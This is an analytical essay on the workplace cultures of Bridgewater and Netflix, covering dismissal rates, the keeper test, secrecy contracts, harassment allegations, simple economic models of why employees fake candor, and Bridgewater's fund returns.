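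At the 2017 rates, about 62 of every 100 Bridgewater recruits would still be there after five years. A company that lost 11% of its staff every year, as Netflix did in 2017, would keep 56. Bridgewater doesn't seem to have lost unusually many people overall, but it lost them early, and the first two years probably filtered recruits more than the interviews did.

Some of these people no doubt quit and others were forced out, but the rates don't distinguish between the two. Business Insider also reports that an employee who talked behind colleagues' backs three times lost her job. The firm also found it hard to recruit engineers to its culture and its Connecticut headquarters, which slowed the replacement of its old computer systems, according to Financial Advisor's *Behind The Bridgewater Shakeup*.

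### The keeper test

In *Reed Hastings says he learned why companies aren’t families* (Fore, 2026), Hastings says Netflix's approach grew out of its 2001 layoffs. The smaller company worked so well, he recalls, that he and his colleagues wondered whether to lay off a third of the staff every year. That was impractical, so they decided to think of the company as a championship sports team. He says a company that calls itself a family should never have a layoff, because "You would never lay off two of your kids".

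Managers pick the team using the keeper test, in which a manager imagines that an employee wants to leave and asks herself whether she would fight to keep him. In the version in Hastings and Meyer's book, quoted by INSEAD, she considers whether she would try to change his mind or accept his resignation, "perhaps with a little relief". If she would be relieved, she should give him a severance package now and look for a star to replace him. The current memo adds a second question, whether she would hire him again knowing what she knows today.

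An employee can fail this test without doing anything wrong. In 2017 Hastings dismissed Neil Hunt, the chief product officer and a close friend for decades, because the company had changed and one of Hunt's subordinates now suited the job better. Patty McCord, who helped create the test, also had to leave. Hastings writes that she wanted to work less and that her departure was "very amicable", though McCord remembers "profound sadness".

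Netflix told managers not to fill quotas or rank employees against each other, which should reduce backstabbing. But it also makes the result depend heavily on one manager's opinion. INSEAD cites the management researchers Jean-François Manzoni and Jean-Louis Barsoux, who argue that once a manager has decided someone is weak, he notices evidence that supports this and dismisses the rest. The keeper test doesn't correct for that, since it relies on the opinion he already holds.

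According to MPR News' *Netflix CEO embraces 'no rules,' but work is anything but chill*, an employee can raise the test herself by asking her boss how hard he would fight to keep her, and if the answer is "not very hard", it may be time to go. Asking could spare her a shock, but employees who are likely to be fired have the most reason to avoid asking.

Netflix softened the wording in June 2024. According to Fortune (2024), Netflix admits in the new memo that the test "can sound scary" and encourages employees to talk regularly with their managers about how they are doing. Netflix also says that managers judge a person's whole record and keep people through short-term difficulties, but the memo still includes the instruction to part ways quickly.

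### What pay and severance do

Netflix says it pays "personal top of market", its estimate of what a person could earn in a similar job elsewhere and what it would pay to keep or replace her. If that estimate is right, a dismissed employee could find similar pay at another company. But The Wall Street Journal reported that Netflix sometimes more than doubled a recruit's previous salary. Barbie Brewer, a former vice president of talent, took a six-figure pay cut when she left.

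Severance covers part of the loss. The memo in force in 2018, quoted in Canadian HR Reporter's *Does Netflix really have a 'culture of fear' problem?*, promised at least four months' full pay in most cases. Suppose an engineer earns $400,000, could earn $300,000 elsewhere and needs six months to find that job. She loses $200,000 while she looks, and severance replaces about $133,000 of it. Her new job then pays $100,000 a year less. The package makes it easier for a manager to dismiss her without guilt, but she still has reason to fear losing such a high salary.

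The threat of dismissal can therefore raise the penalty for staying silent, but it can also make speaking riskier, because the manager an employee needs to criticize may be the one applying the keeper test to her. In the NPR interview that MPR News republished, Hastings said that the people Netflix promotes "often disagree with things", and if employees believe him, they should fear silence more than speaking. The best check would be to compare dismissal rates for people who often objected and people who rarely did, after accounting for the quality of their work.

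### Explaining a dismissal to colleagues

After dismissing someone, Netflix tells other employees why, in an email or at a meeting that staff call a postmortem. The Journal found that these emails could reach hundreds of people across several divisions and be painfully specific about the person's flaws.

There is a reasonable case for giving employees some explanation when a colleague is dismissed. Burton (2023) describes research which found that when employers dismissed low performers, other employees reported feeling happier and stayed longer, while other poor performers tended to quit for fear of being next. One of the researchers, Sajjadiani, said that employers must communicate the reasons. Otherwise, a good employee can't tell whether a colleague left because of bad work or because he annoyed someone. Colin Estep, a former senior engineer at Netflix, told the Journal that the best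 part of working there was knowing that the company would let people go if they weren't working out.

But the company writes the explanation. In August 2018 the chief financial officer, David Wells, told employees by email that a vice president, David Burt, had not been "forthright" about a major employee issue, even when asked directly. A person familiar with the case told the Journal that the issue involved someone's sensitive medical condition and that Burt had been protecting that person's privacy. Colleagues who read only the email would have thought Burt was evasive without knowing that he may have had this reason.

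The dismissed person usually doesn't attend the postmortem. Sean Carey, a former vice president, asked to attend his, and sat with 40 to 50 people while Ted Sarandos, the chief content officer, explained why he no longer suited the job. Carey found the meeting awkward for some people but beneficial. Jibran Kutik, a product designer, said such meetings could become a "pile on" but were generally useful. It's odd that a company which asks people to say things to colleagues' faces discusses a dismissed person's failings in his absence, though his manager should already have told him the main reasons.

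### The 2018 investigation

Journal reporters Shalini Ramachandran and Joe Flint spoke to more than 70 current and former Netflix employees. Many credited the culture with keeping the company full of strong performers who made decisions fast. Many also said that at its worst it could be ruthless, demoralizing, and so transparent that it became dysfunctional. Many saw the keeper test as cover for ordinary office politics. Staff used the word "meme" for a person's current standing with the bosses. An employee whose meme was that their boss's boss disliked their tone had to change quickly or might lose their job.

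Some managers said they felt pressure to fire people or risk looking soft. A former Netflix marketing vice president said her boss fired her in 2014 for not being a "cultural fit". She said she asked the chief talent officer what she could have done differently, and was told she should have been faster to fire a team member she had been trying to help. Netflix denied that anyone told her this, and said she lost her job because of her personal behavior, after a series of conversations. Her disputed account is the Journal's clearest example of how pressure to fire people might spread down through a company without a quota.

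Managers gave people different amounts of warning before dismissal. Andrew Parker, a computer scientist, said his manager had promised that criticism would build up over months before any dismissal. Ernie Tam, an engineer for six years, got about one month's warning. One Monday in 2015 his manager told him he was no longer a star performer, and he left without his laptop and never came back. Earlier managers had given him time to improve after criticizing him, so he had reason to expect the same from this one.

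At a meeting of public relations executives in 2018, one said he came to work every day afraid of losing his job. A vice president, Karen Barragan, asked who else felt that way, and several people raised their hands. According to people familiar with the meeting, she replied, "Good, because fear drives you." Barragan denied saying this and said she had led a discussion meant to remove the stigma from such fears. In both accounts, several executives were afraid but willing to admit it in front of a superior.

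Fear also affected how people treated colleagues who had lost their jobs. One former employee remembered a woman crying as she packed her boxes while her teammates kept away, because they thought helping her would "put a target on their back". In Singapore, human resources officials reprimanded a manager for organizing a collection for a dismissed receptionist, a contract worker who got no severance.

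### How many people Netflix dismissed

Netflix answered partly with numbers, which the Journal set beside industry averages.

| Share of staff per year | Netflix | Average | Companies in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left voluntarily | 4% | 13% | American companies |
| Dismissed | 8% | 6% | American companies |
| All departures | 11% | 13% | Technology companies |

Later summaries have confused these figures. INSEAD dates the 8% rate to 2018, but the Journal published it in October 2018 as the rate for "last year", so it refers to 2017. The first 13% average, from the Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM), counts only people who chose to leave, while the second, from LinkedIn, counts everyone who left a technology company. Netflix's 4% and 8% add up to 12%, not 11%, probably because of rounding.

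The comparison also depends on which average is used. SHRM's *What Is Attrition?* cites a 2022 report with averages of 23% for voluntary departures and 11% for involuntary ones. Netflix's 8% would look low beside those, but the comparison would be unfair because Netflix's figure is from 2017, several years earlier.

Netflix's total turnover was low, but about two-thirds of the people who left had been dismissed, compared with about a third at the average American company. Perhaps few people wanted to leave such a well-paid job. Netflix may also have dismissed some people who would otherwise have quit within the year. It isn't clear how it counted departures that both sides called mutual.

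If the risk were the same for everyone every year, a new employee would have about a 34% chance of being dismissed within five years at an 8% annual rate, compared with 27% at a 6% rate, a noticeable but modest difference. Netflix had about 5,400 full-time employees at the end of 2017, so an 8% rate means roughly 430 dismissals a year, or eight a week. Most employees at other companies hear about only a few dismissals, but Netflix's emails explaining them could reach hundreds of people, so the risk there may have felt much larger than it was.

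### Netflix's reply and the staff surveys

Richard Siklos, a Netflix spokesman, told the Journal that the company dismissed people only for their performance, never because a manager disliked them, and didn't judge managers by how many people they fired. Netflix compared itself to an Olympic team, where being cut is disappointing but not shameful. Its defenders also pointed out that some of the critics were disgruntled employees it had fired.

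Survey results support the claim that most staff were content. Canadian HR Reporter, which carried *Variety*'s reply to the Journal's story, noted that Netflix scored 3.7 out of 5 in more than 800 anonymous Glassdoor reviews. The average for all companies on the site was 3.4, and Disney scored 3.8. Netflix's highest score was for pay, at 4.2 against an average of 3.1, and 87% of reviewers approved of Hastings. More recently, Comparably's *Netflix Retention Score* placed the company in the top 5% of 1,341 companies of similar size, based on answers from 560 employees. People choose whether to fill in these surveys, so the scores are rough.

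Netflix's staff surveys don't measure fear or candor very well. INSEAD quotes a Glassdoor reviewer who wrote that people at Netflix "work in fear" but still recommended working there. Hastings says the company has to hire a "psychological type" that can put fear aside and cares more about good colleagues than about security. Brandon Welch, the former talent executive, told the Journal that Netflix based half of a hiring decision on cultural fit, while other companies where he had worked based 80% on hard skills. Netflix was therefore surveying people it had chosen partly because they could live with the keeper test, so their contentment is as hard to interpret as that of Bridgewater's long-serving staff.

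### Bridgewater's contract

Bridgewater also controlled what people could say outside the firm, including after they left. According to The New York Times, it required every full-time employee to sign a contract with secrecy provisions. Akin Gump's *The NLRB’s Complaint Against Bridgewater and What It Means for Investment Managers* (2016) quotes the main clauses. Employees agreed to keep confidential their terms of employment and "any non-public information" about the firm's business or its current and former staff. This covered pay and how the firm divided responsibilities between departments. They could not give such information to any media outlet, including blogs and social media. A non-disparagement clause barred them from criticizing the firm, its managers, employees or clients "in any manner whatsoever", except as required by law. They also had to take disputes to arbitration individually,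 so they couldn't join a class action. At least some employees also had a non-compete clause restricting their work for rivals.

In 2016 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to act together, challenged the contract after a former employee who had complained of sexual harassment brought a charge. The board's *Complaint and Notice of Hearing* (2016) dates the charge to February 10, and JD Supra dates the complaint to June 30. US law lets employees below the rank of supervisor discuss and protest their pay and working conditions together, whether or not they have a union. The clauses made no exception for this, so an employee who read them literally might keep quiet about things she had a legal right to discuss. The board's argument didn't depend on Bridgewater having enforced the clauses against anyone.

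Lawyers disagreed about how unusual the contract was. Akin Gump, which advises investment firms, called the clauses "garden variety" and warned other fund managers that theirs might be equally vulnerable. Pullman & Comley's *The NLRB's Challenge To Bridgewater's Confidentiality Clauses* described them as more protective than usual. The board had a plausible case whether or not the clauses were unusual, because a federal appeals court had recently upheld its finding against similar ones at the lender Quicken Loans.

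The board withdrew its complaint shortly before the hearing because of a settlement, according to Outten & Golden's *Bridgewater Settlement Spotlights Employers’ Heavy Handed Use of Employment Contract Provisions* (2017). The former employee reportedly received no damages, but Bridgewater released him from his non-compete. Bloomberg Law's *Bridgewater Case Ends Without Ruling on Secrecy Agreement* (2016) reports that the case closed on October 28 without a ruling or any public resolution of the charge that the secrecy provisions were illegal. Even a complete victory for the board would not have protected supervisors, who probably knew the most.

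Three months earlier, in the reply to The New York Times reprinted in *Read the World Largest Hedge Fund's Response to Claims of Harassment* (Shen, 2016), Dalio had written that Bridgewater strongly preferred to let courts or regulators judge claims rather than settle them. He added that the firm had no material adverse judgments in its 40-year history, a record that the settlement left intact.

### Open inside, closed outside

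Meaning Ring's *Be radically transparent* (2019) reproduces Dalio's rule that staff get great transparency on condition that they don't leak, and that the firm will dismiss leakers for unethical behavior. The rule makes sense up to a point, since a manager will share more with 1,500 people if she can trust them to keep it to themselves, and colleagues may admit mistakes more readily if they don't expect the press to report them.

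Bridgewater also needed to keep its trades secret. If outsiders learn that a large fund is about to sell $1 billion of bonds, they can sell first and push the price down. A price 0.1% worse would cost the fund's clients $1 million. The firm banned mobile phones from its trading floor for this reason. In the labor board case, it defended its contract by citing the industry's strict confidentiality rules.

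That reason justifies secrecy about trades and investment methods, but not a ban on disparagement. A former employee who says that her manager humiliated people reveals nothing about the timing of a bond sale. She had no right to keep that opinion to herself inside Bridgewater, yet stating it outside could breach her contract, even if it was true. A narrower contract could have protected the trades and left her free to criticize the company. The distinction between confidential information and criticism also matters for OpenAI's exit agreements.

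Fear of leaks also reduced openness inside the firm. On his website, Dalio lists what Bridgewater kept confidential even from most of its staff, such as the timing of major trades and, at least for a while, matters that the press was likely to distort if they leaked. Only the top 150 or so people could see the most sensitive material. That is a large group by the standards of other companies, but the exception for press leaks could cover almost anything embarrassing, even though Dalio argues that the things hardest to share are especially important to share.

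Netflix had a similar problem. Nearly every employee could see subscriber numbers and the terms of production deals, and its memo lists leaking, harassment and insider trading among the things that need strict rules. When news of Jonathan Friedland's dismissal reached the trade press in 2018, Hastings emailed his executives to say that whoever had leaked it should confess to human resources and would get "a discreet quiet exit" with severance, although Netflix normally explained dismissals to staff. Hastings apologized a few weeks later.

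These rules also distort what outsiders can learn. Dalio complained to the Journal that reporters heard too much from disgruntled employees because happy ones who respected the rules "are not allowed to speak with the media". He offered a list of current and former employees who could speak freely, but Bridgewater would have chosen the names. Anyone else who spoke to a reporter took some risk. In *Pursuing Self-Interest in Harmony With the Laws of the Universe*, a magazine profile of Dalio reproduced by the Cult Education Institute, most of the current and former employees interviewed would talk only anonymously.

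## Former employees on fear and performed candor

Christopher Tarui, whose charge led to the labor board's case, called Bridgewater a "cauldron of fear and intimidation". He had worked there for five years and advised large institutions that invested in its funds. In January 2016 he filed a complaint with Connecticut's human rights commission. The New York Times obtained it through a public records request and reported on it that July.

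### The Tarui complaint

According to Institutional Investor's summary of the Times article, Tarui alleged that a male supervisor had repeatedly pressured him for sex, starting in May 2014, and that top managers warned him to drop the matter when he tried to report it. The Times could not verify this. Tarui had told nobody at first because he feared the details would become public and hurt his chances of promotion. He wrote that the firm's culture left him with "no one I could trust to keep my experience confidential".

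If Tarui's account is right, the firm's openness kept the alleged harassment secret for longer, because Tarui thought a private complaint would circulate as the firm's recordings did. Dalio expected openness to have the opposite effect.

In the reply that Shen reprinted, Dalio said the firm was "exactly the opposite" of what the Times portrayed. Employees could report business problems in a public "issue log" and a quarterly survey. For sensitive matters, they had an anonymous complaint line and an Employee Relations team outside the management chain. He said the firm had always kept these matters confidential. He declined to discuss Tarui's case, citing the legal process and the privacy of the people involved.

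Both men could be right about the complaint channels. A confidential line helps only people who believe it is confidential, and Dalio had spent years teaching his staff that bad things happen in private.

Nobody ever ruled on the allegations. Tarui and Bridgewater jointly asked to withdraw the state complaint in March 2016. According to The New York Times' *Labor Board Challenges Secrecy in Wall Street Contracts*, Tarui dropped the harassment claim as part of a settlement that released him from his two-year non-compete, which let him join the private equity firm Kohlberg Kravis Roberts. Those terms would suit someone with a true complaint who wanted to get on with his career, so they are weak evidence of what happened. The National Labor Relations Board alleged that Bridgewater had suspended him for threatening to file a charge. In its answer, Bridgewater admitted putting him on leave but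 said it had legitimate business reasons and was still paying him a six-figure salary.

### Seven former employees

The Times also interviewed seven people who had worked at or with Bridgewater. *Sexual Harassment Suit Calls World's Largest Hedge Fund a "Cauldron of Fear and Intimidation"* (Shen, 2016) reports that all seven spoke only off the record, presumably meaning anonymously, since the Times used what they said. Several described a video for new hires in which Dalio and other executives confronted a female manager until she broke down in tears. They said the firm no longer showed it. Dalio disputed several of the article's claims, including those about taping, mobile phones and investment returns, but he didn't mention the video.

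Seven people's accounts make it likely that the video existed, but they are far too few to show how common fear was among the 1,500 employees and everyone who had already left.

The Times cited confidentiality agreements as one reason it had so few sources. An older Bridgewater contract that its reporters read was unusually broad. Employees could show its terms only to close family and legal advisers, and had to tell the firm about a subpoena before responding to it. For two years after employees left, Bridgewater could ask them for updates on their new jobs up to four times a year. A former employee who criticized the firm in a newspaper might have to answer its questions about her career a month later.

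### The doubts in Copeland's book

Copeland had many more sources for *The Fund*. He drew on hundreds of interviews, as well as emails, recordings and internal documents, according to a New York Times extract from the book, which gwb-trading (2023) reposted as *How Does the World's Largest Hedge Fund Really Make Its Money?* Dalio replied in *Statement on a Recent Book about Ray Dalio and Bridgewater Associates* that Copeland had collected rumors from dismissed employees and made up dialogue, and that Bridgewater had once turned Copeland down for a job.

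Fortune (2023) noted that Dalio did not mention the book's extensive on-the-record sourcing, including from some of the firm's most senior associates. In Radical Candor's *The Fund*, a podcast interview with Kim Scott, Copeland said that almost everyone in the book appears under their real name, whether or not they spoke to him. The use of a real name therefore does not prove that the person confirmed the story.

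In Copeland's account, employees kept their doubts off the record inside the firm too. An extract in the Australian Financial Review, *The horror of working at the world's biggest hedge fund* (2023), describes employees talking behind Dalio's back about who would be the "chum" in the next meeting, the person thrown to him to attack. The rules banned this kind of talk. About ten people sat through the taped questioning that Dalio later made into a lesson. Almost all of them were senior to the woman he was shouting at, and few defended her. Any who thought he was wrong but stayed silent broke the rule against withholding criticism, but Copeland doesn't describe anyone punishing them for it.

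The woman, Katina Stefanova, had fallen behind on hiring. She told Dalio that he had known about the slow pace and often discussed it with her. He answered that if he had approved it, she was at fault for not telling him he was wrong. A serious flaw in a duty to speak is that a boss can use it to blame his subordinates for their silence when a plan fails.

Stefanova had earlier been harsh herself. A technologist on her team had hired a consultant and hidden it from her. She suspected that Dalio was testing her, so she berated the man for nearly half an hour and told him she intended to fire him. When Dalio and another executive asked her to explain, she said she was only doing what Dalio would have done. He approved the firing in an email copied to most of the firm, which is how the man's wife, who also worked there, found out. The man had done something wrong, but Stefanova seems to have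 made her criticism so severe partly for Dalio's benefit, so performed candor can be harsh too.

Copeland also writes that people spoke most freely where their views had the least effect. Every Monday a large room of employees debated the world economy for hours on camera, but by his account the debate had almost no bearing on how Bridgewater invested. Most research staff "knew not to ask" whether their work affected trades. A new trading rule needed the unanimous approval of Dalio and two deputies in an open vote, and the deputies seldom opposed him. Lawyers for Dalio and the firm denied that he decided the investments and said the system made 98% of the decisions. Even if the lawyers are right, an open vote alongside the company's founder is a poor way to find out what his two deputies think.

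### Favorable accounts

Daria Rose, who interned at Bridgewater in 2017 and 2018, liked it enough that she would have taken a permanent job if she had not gone to law school. She first gave her account in an essay for Business Insider, and Pringle (2024) reports it in *Intern at Ray Dalio’s Bridgewater Associates says she was rated*. Rose thought the constant ratings made meetings more efficient. She could rate managers and chief executives as well as fellow interns. When something went wrong, people knew that day and had a diagnosis within the week.

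When Bridgewater offered her the permanent job, her manager sent her the tape of the discussion about her, and she valued hearing what people said when she wasn't in the room. But that discussion ended in a job offer, and an intern who heard people explain why they didn't want to hire her might have liked the practice less.

There is no obvious reason to doubt Rose, who put her name to this and no longer depended on the firm. She also compared the place to *Black Mirror*, the dystopian television series. A friend of hers once got a negative dot from someone who saw her throw a plastic bottle in the trash instead of the recycling. Rose took this as a sign of how closely people paid attention. The criticism also carried little risk for the critic, who was certainly right and took no position on anything that mattered to the business.

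The most sympathetic study is *An Everyone Culture* (2016), by the Harvard psychologists Robert Kegan and Lisa Laskow Lahey. They presented Bridgewater and two other companies as "deliberately developmental organizations", which treat everyone's personal growth as part of daily work. Their main argument is that people in ordinary companies do a second, unpaid job of hiding their weaknesses and managing what others think of them. A company that got people to show their weaknesses instead could put that effort to use and help them improve.

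This is a good argument, but employees can still do the second job in a firm that requires confession, managing what others think of them by choosing which weaknesses to show. A profile of a software engineer on Bridgewater's own website shows how hard it is to tell a sincere confession from a calculated one. She describes failing at a project because she treated it like a school assignment and didn't ask for help. By the time she tells the story, she has fixed most of the problems and learned her lesson. She may well be sincere, but an employee who wanted a harmless failure to confess would pick a similar one.

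In his reply to the Times, Dalio cited Kegan and Lahey's book as an accurate and independent portrayal of Bridgewater. They had no evident reason to flatter him, but they chose Bridgewater as an example of a theory they favored and studied the firm with its cooperation.

Invited visitors tend to come away impressed. Bill Whitaker, a *60 Minutes* correspondent, said he had expected people to be "almost afraid of their own shadow" but saw nothing of the kind, according to 06880, a local blog. Copeland told Scott that Bridgewater hadn't seemed obviously bad to him either on his first visits as a reporter. He and a colleague once spent about eight hours with Dalio, who answered all their questions. As they left, someone wished the assistant who had been taking notes a happy birthday, and the reporters realized they had paid no attention to her all day.

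### What a fair sample would need

Every account of Bridgewater is subject to some kind of selection or bias. Dismissed employees have a grievance, contented employees want to keep their jobs, and visitors saw what their hosts arranged for them to see. The firm's contract also discouraged people from criticizing it but not from praising it.

Dalio argued in 2023 that a firm as bad as the one Copeland described would not have kept about a third of its staff for more than ten years. That figure is fair evidence that some people could bear working there, but it counts only those who stayed, and the non-compete made leaving for a rival expensive. Copeland told Rational Reminder that many recruits came straight from college and had little idea what a normal workplace was like.

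Online ratings of Bridgewater are inconclusive. Glassdoor's *Bridgewater Associates reviews* gives the firm 3.7 out of 5 from 593 reviews, with 59% willing to recommend it to a friend. Comparably's *Bridgewater Associates Culture* classes 64% of respondents as detractors and 27% as promoters. These results may be compatible, because the usual version of Comparably's scale counts anyone who gives the firm 6 or less out of 10 as a detractor, and someone who gives it a 6 might still recommend it on Glassdoor. Respondents on both sites also chose to take part, so their views may not be representative.

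A fair study would pick people at random from everyone who worked at Bridgewater over, say, ten years, including those it dismissed. Bridgewater would have to release them in writing from the secrecy and non-disparagement clauses, and someone outside the firm would have to keep the answers. About 400 replies would give a margin of error of five percentage points.

Nonresponse would matter more than the number of replies. If half the people contacted replied and 30% of those said they had been afraid to speak, the true share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 15% to 65%, depending on how many of the others had also been afraid.

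The questions would need to be about particular events, such as whether the person had a serious doubt about a superior's decision in the past month, and whether she told him. People would tend to answer a general question like "Is the culture open?" with a slogan. The researchers should ask staff at other hedge funds the same questions, since some fear of the boss is normal on Wall Street.

Even honest survey answers would miss self-censorship that people don't notice in themselves. Scott worked in the Soviet Union in 1990 and assumed that her phone calls home were being recorded, but she believed this had no effect on what she told her parents. Then she called them from New York and noticed that she was talking much more freely.

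### The arithmetic of safe criticism

Suppose an employee notices a serious mistake by her boss. Telling him is worth 1 to her because she cares about the work, but it carries an expected loss of *c*, which depends on how he is likely to take it. If she criticizes something harmless instead, she loses 0.5 in time and minor ill will. If she says nothing, she loses 0.

With no rule, she has no reason to offer the harmless criticism. She tells him about the mistake if 1 − *c* is more than 0, that is, if *c* is below 1.

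Now the company fines silence by 2. Silence is worth −2 to her and harmless criticism −0.5, so she will never stay silent. She raises the real mistake only if 1 − *c* is more than −0.5, which means *c* has to be below 1.5. Raising the fine to 20 changes nothing, because she was already avoiding it. For any fine *f*, she raises the real mistake when

$$c < 1+\min(f,\ 0.5)$$

so the most a fine can add is the cost of the safe alternative.

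The table shows what happens with 100 such employees whose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 5.

| Rule | Real criticism | Safe criticism | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Fine of 0.3 | 26 | 0 | 74 |
| Fine of 2 | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Fine of 20 | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Fine of 2, and every *c* rises by half | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Fine of 2, and every *c* halves | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| No fine, and every *c* halves | 40 | 0 | 60 |

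With a fine of 2, a company that counts its critics sees them rise from 20 to 100 and probably celebrates. But only ten of the new criticisms are real, and the company has to find them among 70 padded ones. The small fine gets six of those ten with no padding. In practice, a small fine might be a manager's mild disappointment when people keep quiet, rather than a quota.

Defenders and critics of candor regimes disagree mainly about the rows in which *c* changes. Defenders argue that a duty lowers *c*, and if it halves *c*, real criticism triples. If recordings, public ratings and the threat of dismissal instead raise *c* by half, the company gets as much real criticism as it had with no rule, plus 80 safe remarks. Rose's experience fits the defenders' case and Tarui's fits the critics'. Both accounts could be accurate, because *c* is probably much lower for an intern rating someone's composure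 than for an employee accusing his supervisor.

Bridgewater used something close to a quota. According to Allbery's (2024) review, *The Fund, by Rob Copeland*, Dalio required employees to report ten or twenty new problems a week in the issue log or lose part of their bonus. If all 1,500 employees had reported ten, the log would have grown by 15,000 entries a week. No company has that many important problems, so most entries had to be minor. Copeland told Scott about investigations into white rice that should have been brown and into the size of the parking passes.

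In 2005, a young investment associate named Holden Karnofsky complained about the peas in the cafeteria salad bar, according to a magazine profile reproduced by the Cult Education Institute. He may simply have disliked the peas, but if employees had to meet a quota for complaints, nobody could have told whether his was sincere.

Criticism that seems safe to make can still hurt the person who receives it. Allbery writes that Dalio would pick an entry from the log, however petty, and use it to judge the worth of whoever was responsible. Such criticism can also hurt the critic. In a story Scott retold from the book, a woman confronted a colleague who had failed to bring bagels to a meeting. Others turned on her and she lost her job, though the firm later reopened the case.

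### Yes men and political correctness

The example takes *c* as given. Two economists have explained why it might be high even when a boss sincerely wants the truth.

Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of Yes Men* (1993) is about a manager who can't measure a subordinate's work directly and so judges it by comparing her findings with his own impression. If her pay depends on the comparison and she has some idea of his impression, she shades her report toward what she thinks he believes, even if he isn't vain. Stronger incentives make her work harder but also make her less honest, so a firm that badly needs honest reports may do better to weaken the link between pay and evaluation.

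Bridgewater also judged job candidates by this standard. Copeland writes that recruiters played candidates the clip of Stefanova's questioning, then asked whether Dalio had treated her fairly. Candidates who were quick to sympathize with her scored poorly. Those who passed had either agreed with the firm or guessed what it wanted to hear, and the test couldn't distinguish between them. A yes man at Bridgewater would criticize people his boss already thought deserved it.

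Stephen Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) describes an adviser who shares the goals of the person she advises but still doesn't tell him the truth. His example is a social scientist who has concluded that an affirmative action policy won't work. If she says so, the policymaker may decide she is a racist and ignore her on everything else, so she has a reason to recommend the policy.

A simplified version with numbers fits Bridgewater fairly well. Suppose a quarter of employees can't bear criticism, and all of them object when a boss questions someone harshly. The rest can take criticism, but half of them think he went too far this time. If everyone speaks honestly, 62.5% of employees object, made up of the 25% who are thin-skinned and 37.5% who aren't. A boss who hears an objection should therefore raise his estimate that the speaker is thin-skinned from 25% to 40%. A tougher employee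 who wants him to take her seriously next week may decide to keep quiet. As more people like her do the same, a larger share of the remaining objections come from thin-skinned employees, so anyone who objects looks even more thin-skinned. If all the tougher employees keep quiet, the boss will be right to conclude that anyone who objects is thin-skinned, but he will never learn that half of the others also thought he went too far.

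In Morris's full model, the decision maker also learns the truth later. That helps the honest adviser, but she may still convey nothing useful now if she cares enough about being heard in the future.

In Prendergast's model, the firm can reduce the problem by separating a person's pay from her boss's opinion of her views. The problem is harder to fix in Morris's model, because the adviser wants to stay useful. Neither model includes a fine for silence like Bridgewater's, but both suggest that people would avoid one by offering criticism that their boss already agreed with or that couldn't make them look weak.

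### Signs of performed candor

Performed candor should leave traces in what employees say:

- Criticism flows mostly downward or sideways. Where everyone has to rate everyone, the number of upward ratings proves nothing, so the comparison should be how severe they are and whether they concern decisions or only manner.
- People criticize a colleague soon after a senior person has done so, and rarely before, as reportedly happened with Dalio's low marks.
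- Reports bunch at the quota. If the rule asks for ten a week and most people file exactly ten on Friday afternoon, they are filling in a form.
- The mistakes people confess are ones they have already fixed, or that everyone knew about.
- After a failure, several people turn out to have expected it, and none of them had objected when it could have helped. Netflix found this after Qwikster.
- Nobody mentions the obvious explanation when it involves the boss. Copeland says that Dalio once found urine on the floor by a urinal, emailed the whole firm and had staff investigate, and that nobody felt comfortable suggesting it might be his own.

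Most of these signs have innocent explanations. Junior people make more mistakes than senior ones, so they should get more criticism, and a senior person may speak first because she noticed the problem first. A company would learn more by following each sign over time, or by comparing teams, than from a single reading. It would also have to avoid rewarding people for improving the numbers. If managers scored upward criticism, employees would soon give their bosses compliments disguised as criticism.

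## Results, and what the firms later changed

Bridgewater and Netflix both credit their cultures with their success, and Bridgewater calls its culture "our competitive edge" on its website. An investment firm seems like a good place to test that claim, because its yearly results are a single number.

### Pure Alpha's returns

Bridgewater's flagship fund, Pure Alpha, started in 1991. It is a macro fund, which bets on broad movements in things like interest rates and currencies. Fortune (2017) reported that the firm had made nearly $50 billion for investors by the end of 2016, more than any other hedge fund in history. Large funds can make more dollars with lower percentage returns, since a 3% gain on $80 billion is worth as much as a 48% gain on $5 billion. But the early percentage returns were excellent too. In 2010 the fund appears to have gained more than 34%.

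The poor years began in 2012. Burton (2023), in *A prior office romance disrupted the first year on the job*, put the fund's return since then at about 3.5% a year, apparently up to October 2023. The fund then lost heavily in November and December. The table extends the record to later years and shows what $100 invested at the start of 2012 would have been worth.

| Period | Pure Alpha's return | Value of the $100 at the end |
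|---|---|---|
| January 2012 to October 2023 | about 3.5% a year | $150 |
| November and December 2023 | about −14% | $129 |
| 2024 | about 10% | $142 |
| 2025 | 34% | $190 |
| January to September 2026 | 18.4% | $225 |

The late-2023 loss is the difference between a gain of 7.5% through October and a loss of 7.6% for the full year. The 2024 figure follows from Institutional Investor (2026), which gives an average of 11% a year for 2023 to 2025. The table also fits the average of less than 3% a year from 2012 to 2024 that Kumar (2026), in *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw among top hedge fund gainers of 2025*, reports. The latest figure comes from Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater’s Pure Alpha up 18.4% YTD as macro strategy rebounds* (2026). (Kumar calls 2025 the fund's best year ever and Institutional Investor calls it the best since 2010. They can't both be right about the percentage.)

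These dates are evidence against the rating system. In Copeland's account, the consultant who built it arrived in 2009, and employees were rating one another on iPads by about the end of 2011, so most of the best years came before the ratings. In 2017, when the firm had collected some 3 million ratings, Financial Advisor described Dalio as looking for a successor to help end "five years of middling performance". The recovery came after new management had scaled the system back. The dates are weaker evidence against the duty to criticize, which was already in Dalio's philosophy statement in the 1990s and so was in force in both good and bad years.

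### Other explanations for the returns

Success may have caused some of the decline by making the fund too big. Suppose a fund can make $5 billion a year from its trades, however much money it manages. It returns 10% on $50 billion but only 5% on $100 billion, even though its researchers are just as good. Bridgewater was managing $100 billion by 2011, and its current managers evidently think size hurt returns. Schatzker (2023), in *Ray Dalio is out at Bridgewater*, reported that they were capping Pure Alpha at about $70 billion, about 30% below its peak. They later lowered the target to $50–60 billion.

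Low interest rates also calmed the markets that macro funds depend on, according to InvestmentNews' *Bridgewater soars 26% to lead pack of biggest hedge funds* (2025). That explains some of Pure Alpha's poor decade, but not the end of it. From 2020 to 2023 Pure Alpha lost more than 4% in total, while an index of macro funds facing the same interest rates gained almost 24%.

Frank research meetings also had limited influence on the fund's results, because they didn't necessarily change its trades. According to Financial Advisor (2024), Bridgewater trades largely by rules that its staff developed over decades and put into a computer model. Employees needed Dalio's approval to change the model, and former employees said he wasn't always open to changes.

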